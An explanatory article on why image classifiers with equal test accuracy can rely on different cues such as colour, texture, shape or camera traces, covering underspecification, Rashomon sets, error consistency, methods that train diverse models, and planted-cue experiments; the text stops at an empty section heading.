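# How image classifiers with equal accuracy can rely on different cues: colour, texture, shape and features people cannot see

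## What test accuracy measures and what it leaves open

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "school bus". Nearly all modern classifiers are deep neural networks. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) describes such a network as a very large collection of simple units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies them by the weights, adds them up, transforms the sum and passes it on. The network takes in pixel values and produces a score for every label on the list, and the label with the highest score is its answer.

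During training, a program repeatedly feeds labelled images through the network, measures how far the scores are from the right labels, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The labels give the right answer for each image but not the reason for it, so the network can learn to use anything in the pixels that lowers the error.

A network could also do well by memorising its training images, so developers test it on labelled images that they held back. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. When the held-back images come from the same source as the training images, usually through a random split of one collection, the share that the network labels correctly is its in-distribution accuracy. The best-known collection is ImageNet. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky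 and colleagues trained a network named AlexNet on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs and tested it on 50,000 new ones from 1,000 classes. The true label was missing from its top five guesses for 16.4% of the test images, compared with 25.8% for a different type of method the year before. Wichmann and Geirhos report that the best systems had brought this error rate below 1% by 2023.

AlexNet was a convolutional neural network, or CNN, one of the two main families of image network. A CNN uses small filters, each a grid of weights a few pixels across. It slides every filter over the whole image and records how well each spot matches. The next layer does the same to those records, so units in later layers respond to larger areas of the image. The other family, the vision transformer, cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Every layer then compares each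 patch with all the others and mixes information between them. Many vision transformers add one more list of numbers, the CLS token, which does not correspond to any patch and collects information from the whole image for the final classification.

### Two fish and three rules

A cue is a property of an image, such as colour, texture or outline, that helps predict its label. Suppose a museum wants to sort photographs of two kinds of fish. Kind A is orange and striped, and kind B is blue and plain. One photographer took all the pictures of A and another took all the pictures of B, so each set of pictures also has a faint pixel pattern from that photographer's camera.

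The stripes are a texture cue. Texture is the local structure of a surface, and a small piece is enough to recognise it. Shape is the overall outline and arrangement of parts, and recognising it takes most of the object. The museum's two fish have the same outline, so shape does not distinguish them. The camera pattern is an unseen cue, which means that it predicts the label but people cannot perceive it or do not notice it.

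That last cue has real counterparts. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, examined 47 pretrained image networks and found that the activity inside many of them carried traces of the camera and of how the file had been processed. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, then deliberately turned such traces into cues. They linked each ImageNet class to its own file-compression setting, varied the strength of the link, and trained networks on the resulting images. Stronger links raised accuracy on test images with the same link, but accuracy on the original test images dropped once the link was strong.

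Now take three classifiers for the museum. One answers "A" when the fish is orange, one when it has stripes, and one when the first camera's pattern is present. On held-back photographs from the collection, all three score 100%. Their rules differ only on photographs that the museum does not have. With two values for each cue there are eight possible combinations:

| Colour | Surface | Camera | Colour rule | Stripe rule | Camera rule |
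|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| orange | striped | first | A | A | A |
| orange | striped | second | A | A | B |
| orange | plain | first | A | B | A |
| orange | plain | second | A | B | B |
| blue | striped | first | B | A | A |
| blue | striped | second | B | A | B |
| blue | plain | first | B | B | A |
| blue | plain | second | B | B | B |

All three rules agree on only the top and bottom rows, and every photograph in the museum's collection falls into one of those two. Any two rules agree on four rows. The colour and stripe rules, for instance, agree on the top two and the bottom two. A larger test set would not help tell the rules apart, since a million more photographs from the same two photographers would fall into the same two rows.

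Suppose instead that the same classifiers are tested on images in which all eight rows are equally common, and that stripes determine the kind. The stripe rule still scores 100%. The colour rule and the camera rule each agree with the stripe rule on half the rows, so each scores 50%, no better than chance.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a tiny network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could solve this task by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new images of the same kind but fell to random guessing when location no longer predicted the answer, so it had learned to use location. According to the paper, a CNN could not have learned the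 location rule because of its architecture, so the data alone did not determine which rule the network learned. Researchers use the term underspecification when one training procedure can return many models that have equal in-distribution accuracy but behave differently elsewhere.

Location in that experiment was a shortcut, a cue that works on the training and test images but fails where people mean to use the model. Whether a cue is a shortcut therefore depends on the intended use. The camera rule would work for the museum if the same two photographers took every future picture of these fish, each photographing only one kind with their own camera, but it would fail if they swapped cameras.

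### What half a percent of the images can hide

In real image collections, the cues do not always point to the same class. Suppose they conflict in 0.5% of the test images, which is 50 images in a test of 10,000. Suppose also that every classifier gets some of the same other images wrong because they are blurred or mislabelled, so that each scores about 95%.

Take two rules that give identical answers on everything except those 50 images. On the other 9,950 they have the same number of right answers, so any gap between their scores must come from the 50. If one rule alone is right on *b* of them and the other alone is right on *c*, then

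gap in accuracy = (*b* − *c*) / 10,000, where *b* + *c* is at most 50.

If two rules disagree on 50 of 10,000 test images, their accuracies differ by at most 0.5 percentage points. The gap is that large only if the same rule is right on all 50. If one rule is right on 30 and the other on 20, the gap is 0.1 points. If each is right on 25, their accuracies are equal.

A test set is a sample, and another sample would have produced a slightly different score. A course handout from Oberlin College gives the usual formula: the standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* images is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For 95% accuracy on 10,000 images, that is about 0.2 points, and the customary 95% interval extends roughly 0.4 points either way. The 30-to-20 split yields a gap half the size of the standard error. If two teams tested their classifiers on separate samples of 10,000 images, the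 standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 0.3 points, so even the full 0.5 points would fall short of the conventional threshold for a significant difference.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, a 2025 paper on tests of language models, recommends a paired comparison, in which two models are compared item by item on the same questions so that the difficulties they share cancel out. This takes little extra work and gives a more precise result. With the fish, the spoiled photographs no longer add noise, and the standard error of the gap shrinks to about 0.07 points. A split of 50 to 0 would then be clearly distinguishable from chance, though 30 to 20 still would not. Even the 50 to 0 split would show only that the two classifiers differ. To say that one relies on colour and the other on stripes, someone has to find out what sets those 50 images apart.

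### Same answers, same cues, same activity

People who call two models "the same" may mean that the models give the same answers, use the same cues, or have similar internal activity. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

The easiest way to compare two classifiers is by their answers. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) survey the available measures and warn that comparing accuracies hides a good deal, since it reduces each model to one number. A finer measure is disagreement, the share of images on which two models give different labels. It can be as low as the difference between their error rates and as high as the sum. Two classifiers with 95% accuracy can therefore disagree on anywhere from 0 to 10% of images, or up to 1,000 in a test set of 10,000.

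A related measure, error consistency, captures whether two classifiers fail on the same images more often than expected by chance. Two independent classifiers that are each 95% accurate will, by chance alone, both be right or both be wrong on about 90.5% of images. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) therefore tests an observed value against simulated pairs of independent classifiers with matching accuracies. But all such measures depend on the images used. The three fish rules never disagree on the museum's original test set, and Klabunde and colleagues caution that high agreement may only mean that the inputs were easy.

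To learn whether two models use the same cues, one has to change the images. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) tests a model by altering one attribute of the input, leaving the rest alone, and checking whether the model's error rises. It defines two models as similar if the same set of alterations leaves both unharmed. Recolouring the museum's fish at random, for example, would raise the error of the colour rule only. The method can only test alterations that somebody has thought of, and few people would think to alter the traces left by the camera.

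In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) distinguish between reliance and cue preference. Reliance is how much a model's correct answers depend on a cue, and researchers measure it by removing or changing the cue. For example, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) suppresses colour by turning images grey, shape by shuffling pieces of them, and texture by smoothing them with a filter. The usual measure is retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals, so a model that drops from 95% to 76% retains 0.8. Cue preference is which cue a model follows when two cues point to different labels, as in a picture of an orange fish without stripes. The well-known finding that ImageNet-trained CNNs favour texture over shape is about preference.

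A classifier can always prefer colour to another cue and still lose no accuracy when colour is removed. A fourth fish classifier, for example, might add up the evidence from colour and stripes but give colour double weight. It follows colour whenever the two cues conflict, so its preference for colour is total. If the photographs are turned grey, it still gets every fish right from the stripes alone, so its retained accuracy is 1. If the colours are swapped instead, it gets every fish wrong. A figure for reliance is therefore hard to interpret without a description of how the experimenters changed the images.

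Models that behave identically can also differ in their internal representations, the patterns of activity that an image produces in their layers. In the simplest case, the units in a layer are shuffled and their connections rewired to match, so each unit has a different role but every answer stays the same. Differences also arise without deliberate rewiring. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) describes two small networks, trained on the same task to an accuracy of about 0.99, whose hidden units divided the data along clearly different lines. Conversely, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show for simple networks that similar representations can go with different functions.

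Researchers often study a representation with a probing classifier, a simple model trained to predict some property of the image from the network's activity. If it succeeds, the property is decodable. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018), which considers brains as well as networks, explains that this is informative because a unit further along could read whatever a simple linear classifier can. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a network may carry leftover information that no later step uses. Colour may well be decodable in the early layers of a network that follows the stripe rule, because the pixels contain colour, even though changing the colour never changes the network's answer.

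Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes, from one to ten, until it made no mistakes. They used probes to read the count from its layers, and they also copied pieces of activity from one image's run into another's to see whether the answer changed. In the final layers, probes read the count from the patches containing shapes with over 90% accuracy, but copying those patches didn't change the answer. In the middle layers, copying them could change the answer, although the probes recovered the count poorly. The study tested one model on a toy task, with 20 pairs of images for the copying, so it doesn't show how common this mismatch is in ordinary classifiers. It does show that how well a probe can decode information doesn't establish whether the model uses it. Besides decoding, Ramos and colleagues varied how the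 training and test images had been processed, and found that this alone could change which object label the model predicted.

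## Why one dataset admits many equally accurate classifiers

The three rules for the museum's fish are equally accurate because the example was built that way, but such ties are also common in real data. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. His simplest case is an equation that predicts a quantity from five variables chosen out of 30. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting equations fit within 1% of the best one. Breiman illustrated this with three equations that use 14 different variables in total. Only one variable appears in more than one equation, so a different set of variables appears to matter in each.

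Breiman once trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that nobody could therefore tell from the data which model had generated it.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, define the set of near-optimal classifiers as

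*F*<sup>ε</sup> = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ ε }

Here *F* contains every classifier under consideration, for example every setting of the weights in one network. *L*(*f*) is the average error of classifier *f* on new images from the training source, and ε is a small tolerance. Many researchers call this a Rashomon set. All three fish rules belong to this set even when ε is zero.

The definition covers which good classifiers exist, but not which of them a training run will return or how they behave on images from elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "underspecification" to include both. Its simplest example is a simulated epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine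 only that difference. A β of 0.3 per day with a *D* of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.4 with a *D* of 5 days. In the simulation, two models that fitted the early data identically predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. The arbitrary starting value of *D* in the fitting procedure determined which forecast it produced.

### How far two accurate models can disagree

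An image in these tests has one correct label, so if two classifiers give it different labels, at least one of them is wrong. Every disagreement therefore falls on an image that at least one of the two gets wrong. If their error rates are *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub>, then

share of images on which they disagree ≤ *e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub>

Two classifiers with 95% accuracy each fail on 5% of the images, so they can disagree on at most 10%. They reach this limit only if they never fail on the same image.

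The limit applies to the average over all images from the training source, and it weakens quickly for any particular kind of image. For a kind that makes up a share *w* of the source, two classifiers can disagree on at most (*e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub>)/*w* of the images, even if all their disagreements fall on that kind. If the kind makes up half of the source, two 95% classifiers can disagree on at most 20% of its images. If it makes up a tenth or less, they can disagree on all of them. If it never occurs in the source, their accuracies don't limit how much they can disagree on it. For example, the colour rule and the stripe rule make no errors on the museum's photographs, yet they disagree on half of the eight possible combinations.

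D'Amour and colleagues also proved a version of this for a simplified network, in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and only the second layer learns. If two such networks have different random first layers, and the networks and their training set are very large, their error on ordinary data is indistinguishable. But a small shift of the inputs can roughly triple either network's error while barely affecting the other's.

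### Failures that the data force

Sometimes the data do favour one cue over another, but it is the wrong one. Ignoring the cameras, suppose that 3% of the museum's photographs are too blurred to show stripes, while the colour is always clear. The stripe rule has to guess on those, so it scores about 98.5%, while the colour rule still scores 100%. A rule that uses stripes where they are visible and colour elsewhere also scores 100%, but no classifier can get a perfect score without using colour on the blurred photographs. If the museum later adds blurred photographs of kind A fish that happen to be blue, every classifier with a perfect score on the old collection will label them B.

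D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Their real-world example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the image doesn't show, in which case a model that ignored the ink would have scored worse.

In the museum's original collection, by contrast, colour and stripes predict the label equally well, so the test score gives no reason to choose one over the other. D'Amour and colleagues argue that many perception tasks are like this, because the object itself contains enough information to determine the label. The difference matters when fixing a model, because removing a shortcut lowers in-distribution accuracy if the best score depends on that shortcut, but need not lower it if other cues work equally well.

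Retraining can help show whether the data force a failure or leave the choice of classifier open. If the data force the failure, all models trained in the same way should show it, so large differences between them show that the choice was open. If they all fail alike, the choice may still have been open, because the training procedure may have led every model to the same easy cue.

### Retraining the same network

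D'Amour and colleagues ran this test on two image networks. They trained ResNet-50, a standard CNN, on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. They also took BiT, a larger CNN already trained on 300 million images, and trained it further on ImageNet 30 times, varying the seed and how they set the starting values for the new training.

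They then stress-tested every model on images that differed from the training source in some chosen way. One set was the ImageNet test images with heavy artificial damage. The other, ObjectNet, is a collection of new photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table shows the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across the retrained models in brackets.

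| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 models) | BiT (30 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 models' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. On pixelated images, the range within two standard deviations of the average was about 15% to 24.5%. Chance variation from a test of 50,000 images would be only about 0.2 points, so it can't explain that spread. Picking the model with the best accuracy on ordinary images wouldn't have helped much, because that accuracy had no clear correlation with accuracy on the damaged images. Its correlation with accuracy on ObjectNet was weak for ResNet-50 and moderate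 for BiT.

Average accuracy on ObjectNet barely changed from one run to the next, but the labels given to individual images often did. Two ResNet-50 models disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet images on average, compared with 24.5% of ordinary images from the same classes. For BiT, the figures were 25% and 9%. In some of these disagreements both labels are wrong, which is inevitable when a model gets only a quarter of the images right.

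Over the whole ordinary test set, pairs of ResNet-50 models disagreed on 16% of images. Each model misclassified about 24%, so a pair that shared no mistakes would have disagreed on about 48%. On average, therefore, each model must also have misclassified at least two-thirds of the images that the other got wrong.

The evidence from medical imaging is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting values for the last stage of training. The copies differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test. The difference was statistically significant, but the comparison used only 287 photographs from the new camera. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier also varied more within some skin types than they did overall. This looked like more than sampling noise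 for only one type, which had 798 images, and the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

These experiments show that the random seed alone can change how a classifier behaves on unfamiliar images without changing its test score. They do not identify which cues a classifier uses. A model that classifies pixelated images unusually well may depend less on fine texture, or it may have some other advantage.

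More recent work examines where classifiers disagree. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) treats eight classifiers from three CNN families as a sample from a Rashomon set, and compares disagreement within families to disagreement between them. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) measures disagreement in networks' internal activity instead of their labels. It compares which training images are closest to a new image in each of three networks, and predicts from one network's activity how much the three results will differ. A predictor trained on ImageNet also worked on other collections, though better on some than on others. So this kind of disagreement isn't random, and a developer could use it to find images worth checking by hand.

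### Whether equally accurate models make the same mistakes

The overlap between the ResNet-50 models' errors would mean little if chance could produce it. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to correct for this. If two independent classifiers have accuracies *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong is

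*c*<sub>exp</sub> = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)

and error consistency is

κ = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)

where *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the share actually observed. A κ of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and a κ of 1 means that the two always succeed and fail together. For two classifiers with 95% accuracy, *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 0.905. If half of each one's errors are shared, they are both right or both wrong on 95% of images, and κ is (0.95 − 0.905)/0.095, or about 0.47.

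Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 ImageNet-trained CNNs with one another and with people on ordinary photographs, line drawings, silhouettes, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. On all three kinds of altered image, the CNNs were more consistent with one another than people were with each other. The highest consistency, 0.79, was between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer network from a different family. Consistency between CNNs and people was close to zero on the line drawings and the pictures with mixed shape and texture.

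This is compatible with the retraining experiments. D'Amour and colleagues' disagreement figures imply a κ of at least 0.56 for their ResNet-50 models on ordinary ImageNet images, so those models were also highly consistent on such images. Ordinary training seems to produce classifiers from a fairly small part of the near-optimal set. These classifiers behave alike in many ways but still differ on some unfamiliar images.

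High consistency doesn't prove that two models use the same cues, either. Geirhos and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy. They give the example of two sorting programs that use different methods but always return the same list. In the museum, a colour rule and a stripe rule might both fail on the same few photographs because the photographs are too dark to show anything.

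The measure also works poorly for very accurate models. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* points out that κ is undefined when both classifiers are perfect and always 0 when exactly one of them is. It recommends at least 1,000 images per comparison and accuracies around 75%, never above 90%. The 0.79 came from only 160 line drawings. When the study recalculated an influential comparison of 52 models with people, the gap between people and machines remained, but many of the differences between models were too small to be reliable.

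That gap has since narrowed on some tests. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models compared with people. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested how models group separate visual elements into wholes, and the strongest recent models reached 0.54 to 0.59, above the average between two people. Accuracy didn't guarantee agreement with people. SigLIP, a network trained on images with captions, was more accurate than people, but its successes correlated at only 0.53 with how easy people found each item. For Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, the correlation was 0.81.

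### Training models to disagree

Ordinary training tends to produce classifiers that rely on whichever cue is easiest to learn, so even a hundred retrained models might all use colour. Retraining would then miss the near-optimal classifiers that use other cues. Three methods from 2022 are designed to find them.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed one called D-BAT. It trains a first model in the usual way. It then trains a second model to give the right answers on the training images and to contradict the first model on a separate set of unlabelled images. For a task with two classes, the second model pays a penalty on each unlabelled image of

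−log( *p*<sub>1</sub>(0)·*p*<sub>2</sub>(1) + *p*<sub>1</sub>(1)·*p*<sub>2</sub>(0) )

where *p*<sub>1</sub>(0) is the probability that the first model gives to class 0, and so on. The sum in brackets is the probability that the two models would differ if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both give class 1 a probability of 0.9, that sum is 0.18 and the penalty is about 1.7. If the second model gives class 1 only 0.1, the sum rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.2.

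Training a second model to disagree with the first on unlabelled images can uncover a second cue. Suppose that colour and shape each take the value 0 or 1, and that both always equal the label in training. The training images then determine the answer only for the two combinations in which colour and shape match. If the first model follows colour, a second model that fits the training images and contradicts the first on the other two combinations must follow shape. Pagliardini and colleagues prove this result for unlabelled images that cover the missing combinations evenly.

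They also tried D-BAT on handwritten digits. Each digit had its own colour in training, but the colours were random in the test. An ordinarily trained model got 12% right, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The better of the two D-BAT models got 90%. So the same kind of network, with the same labelled images, could learn to classify the digits by shape.

D-BAT's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of unlabelled images. In another test, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck, and both halves predicted the label in training. When only the photograph still predicted the label, ordinary training scored 50%, which is chance. D-BAT scored 73% if its unlabelled images came from the same source as the test images, but only 58% if they showed other things, such as frogs and cats. Pagliardini and colleagues also warn that if the unlabelled images are easy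 to tell apart from the training images, the second model can keep using the first model's cue and reverse its answers whenever it detects an unlabelled image.

Lee and colleagues point out that two models can disagree on every unlabelled image and still rely on exactly the same features. Their method, DivDis, therefore trains several output layers, called heads, on top of one shared network and makes their answers on unlabelled images as close to statistically independent as possible, so that knowing one head's answer should give no hint of another's. A person then labels a few of the images on which the heads differ most, and those labels are used to choose a head. If cows always stand on grass and camels on sand in the training images, a single labelled photograph of a cow in the desert can show which head relies on the animal and which on the background.

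The researchers tested DivDis on bird photographs. In the training photographs, the background, land or water, always matched the type of bird. They measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a model handled worst. A pair of ordinarily trained models reached 35%. Using the extra labels to choose the better of the two raised this only to 36%, whereas DivDis reached 82%. The labels barely helped the ordinary pair because neither model had learned to rely on the bird.

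In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) used four cues rather than two. They built each image from four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, each tile alone was enough to predict the label. To find out which tile a model used, they tested it on four sets of images. A different tile was the only one that still predicted the label in each set. An ordinarily trained network scored over 99% when that tile was the handwritten digit and about 50%, which is chance, when it was any of the others.

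Their method works on input gradients, which record how much a model's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. It trains several models at once and pushes their gradients to be at right angles, so that a small change to the image that sways one model has little effect on the others. On its own this mostly produced models that depended on a few isolated pixels. Teney and colleagues therefore added a second requirement, that each model respond mainly to the kinds of variation found in a collection of unlabelled images. With eight models and some further training, the best model for each tile came close to what a network can achieve when it trains on that tile's own test conditions:

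| Tile that predicts the label | Ordinary training | Best of eight diverse models | Trained on the test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| House number | 50.0% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Clothing | about 50% | 81.4% | 80.8% |
| Vehicle | 50.0% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

The diverse models show that neither the data nor the architecture ruled out the three tiles that the ordinary networks all ignored. Retraining did not show this, because it kept producing networks that ignored the same tiles. But the researchers had planted these cues and knew what to look for. On everyday photographs, the gains were often much smaller. On a collection of 65 kinds of household and office items, D-BAT's best single model scored 51.1%, compared with 50.4% for ordinary training, a difference within the noise.

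Some successors use disagreement between heads to detect images that probably belong to none of the known classes. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) trains heads to disagree on unlabelled images, then flags new images on which they disagree. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) applies a similar idea to aerial and satellite images. During training it blurs each image with a probability of 30%, and trains all heads to give the right label on clear images and to disagree on blurred ones. Heads trained this way could still use the same cues on clear images, so the method is weaker evidence about cues than the four-tile experiment.

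In-distribution accuracy also can't guide the choice among a set of diverse models. Teney and colleagues trained sets of classifiers on tumour images from one group of hospitals and tested them on images from another hospital. Accuracy at the original hospitals did not predict accuracy at the new one. A labelled sample of fewer than 1,000 images from the new hospital, 1% of those available, was enough to rank the models almost perfectly.

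## Experiments with planted cues

Teney and colleagues could tell which tile a network relied on because they had built the images. Other researchers have used the same design. They choose the cues, make training images in which every cue predicts the label equally well, train a network in the usual way, and test it on images that combine the cues differently. For the museum, this would mean training on its orange striped fish and blue plain fish, then testing on painted fish with the combinations its collection lacks, orange plain and blue striped. Because the cues are equally reliable in training, a network's preference for one must come from something other than reliability.

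*Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (Wolnitza and Dellen, 2019) describes an early and very simple experiment of this kind. The images were black and white, 30 pixels on a side, and belonged to three classes. The class determined whether the dots in an image were spread evenly, gathered in the centre or gathered in the corner. It also determined how many of the image's three small symbols were pluses rather than crosses. A small network trained on these images scored 97.5% on new images of the same kind. It scored 96.2% on images with only the dots and 33.3%, no better than chance, on images with only the symbols.

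The network could have learned the symbols. When Wolnitza and Dellen trained it on images with symbols alone, it scored 100%, but it needed about 850 passes through the training images, compared with 95 for the dots alone. They then gave 23% of the training images a scatter of dots from the wrong class. A network trained on this set scored 85% on symbols alone and 77% on dots alone, so it had learned to use both.

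Removing one cue from the test images also changes them in other ways, which can affect accuracy. A network trained only on dots scored 99% on dots, but 79% when the images also contained symbols, even though the dots were just as informative. Recombining the cues avoids this problem because every test image still contains all of them.

### Colour, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, applied the design to shape, texture and colour. Each image in their Trifeature collection shows one of ten shapes, filled with one of ten textures, in one of ten colours. They made 100 versions of each of the 1,000 combinations, varying position and rotation. From these they drew training sets in which two properties always went together. In one set, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, so that either shape or colour was enough to identify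 the label and texture was irrelevant. They trained two CNNs, AlexNet and ResNet-50.

They then trained a linear classifier to predict each property from the activity in each network's upper layers, using images in which the three properties varied independently. They did the same with an untrained network with random weights. Comparing the results showed whether training had made a property easier or harder to decode.

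When colour and shape both predicted the label, colour was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet and shape much less so. When shape and texture both predicted it, shape was more decodable than texture. The ranking was the same in ResNet-50. Although shape predicted the label perfectly, it was less decodable after training than before in some layers of AlexNet.

The untrained networks already had this order, with colour the most decodable, then shape, then texture. Colour can be decoded before training because even a random filter responds differently to red and to blue. A researcher can therefore roughly predict, before training a network, which cue it will favour.

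A network may not use a cue that can be decoded from it, as Huang and Chang's counting network showed. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen tested directly which cues a network used, but with strings of 32 zeros and ones instead of images. Half of each string contained an easy cue, which a single linear layer could extract. The other half contained a hard cue, which depended on whether two digits were the same or different. The hard cue matched the label in 90% of strings, and the researchers varied how often the easy cue matched it, from 50% to 100%. They measured the network's reliance on each cue by testing it on strings in which the other cue no longer predicted the label.

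The network relied on the hard cue when the easy one was unreliable, but when the easy cue was right 80% of the time, the network relied on it more than on the hard cue, which was right 90% of the time. More powerful decoders also recovered little of the hard cue from the network's activity. So an easy cue can suppress a more reliable one. A network that switched completely to the easy cue would lose ten points of accuracy, but a developer would notice only if they knew the better cue existed. The training set had only 256 strings, and a larger one might have changed the point at which the network switched.

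### A separate score for each cue

Hermann and Lampinen's image experiments measured activity. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, measured answers, and their scoring method makes the results easy to interpret. Suppose there are several cues and each can take *L* values. In the training set all the cues change together, so an image with the first colour also has the first shape and the first size. Scimeca and colleagues call this a diagonal set, because in a grid of colours against shapes its images lie on the diagonal. The test set contains every cell of the grid equally often. The score for a cue is

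acc<sub>*k*</sub> = share of test images on which the network's answer equals the value of cue *k*

A network that follows one cue perfectly scores 1/*L* on every other cue. If it always answers with the colour's number, for example, its answer matches the shape's number only when colour and shape have the same number. Each colour appears equally often with each of the *L* shapes, and only one of those shapes has the same number, so this happens on 1/*L* of the images. No network can therefore score 100% on two cues at once. With two values per cue, the score on the other cue is 50%, which is what the colour rule scored when stripes determined the kind of fish.

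The researchers first used simple shapes on a black background, with four cues (colour, shape, size and orientation) and three values for each. They trained a fully connected network, a 20-layer CNN and a vision transformer. All three scored close to 100% on colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored about 33.3% on each of the other cues, which matches the proven score for a network that follows colour alone. The CNN also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in decreasing order. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks relied on size instead.

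On photographs of faces, the cues were ethnicity, gender and age, with two values each. The networks were fully accurate on faces in which the three cues agreed. When the cues were recombined, ethnicity had the highest score, followed by gender and then age, but none of the three accounted for the full accuracy. Scimeca and colleagues suggest that the networks had found another, unlabelled cue, but a mixture of the three could also produce this pattern. A classifier that took a majority vote among them would be perfect on the training combinations and would score 75% on each cue, because it would go against a cue only when the other two both disagreed with it.

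Scimeca and colleagues repeated the training ten times with different random starting weights, and the ranking of the cues held. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, changing the random seed affected how accurately the networks classified pixelated images.

### Whether simple rules are more common

Scimeca and colleagues explain the ranking by the number of weight settings that produce each rule. Far more of a network's possible weight settings may produce a simple rule than a complicated one. If so, training is more likely to end at a simple rule, even when a complicated one fits the data equally well.

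The argument measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. Earlier theoretical work suggests that the probability *p*(*f*) of getting rule *f* from randomly chosen weights has an approximate upper limit:

*p*(*f*) ≲ 2<sup>−*aK*(*f*) + *b*</sup>

Here *K*(*f*) is the complexity of the rule, and *a* and *b* are constants. If *a* is 1, every extra ten bits of complexity divides the limit by about 1,000.

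Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so the researchers estimated it by finding the smallest version of their CNN that could learn each cue with under 1% error on the training images. Colour took about 1,200 weights, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. The CNN preferred the cues in the same order.

They also looked for direct evidence that colour rules occupy more of the range of possible weight settings. They trained networks to follow a particular cue, shifted the weights by varying amounts, and trained again on the diagonal set. Networks that began near a colour rule returned to colour even after large shifts, while those that began near a shape, size or orientation rule drifted towards colour. In another test, the researchers found a path of weight settings from a colour rule to an orientation rule along which every network fitted the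 diagonal set. Networks along most of this path relied mainly on colour.

These tests support the explanation but don't settle it. The complexity estimate depends on what a small network learns, so it measures ease of learning as well as simplicity. The weight-shifting test also depends on retraining, and it ranked shape ahead of size, whereas the CNN preferred size to shape. Neither test counts weight settings across the whole space.

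### How extreme the bias is

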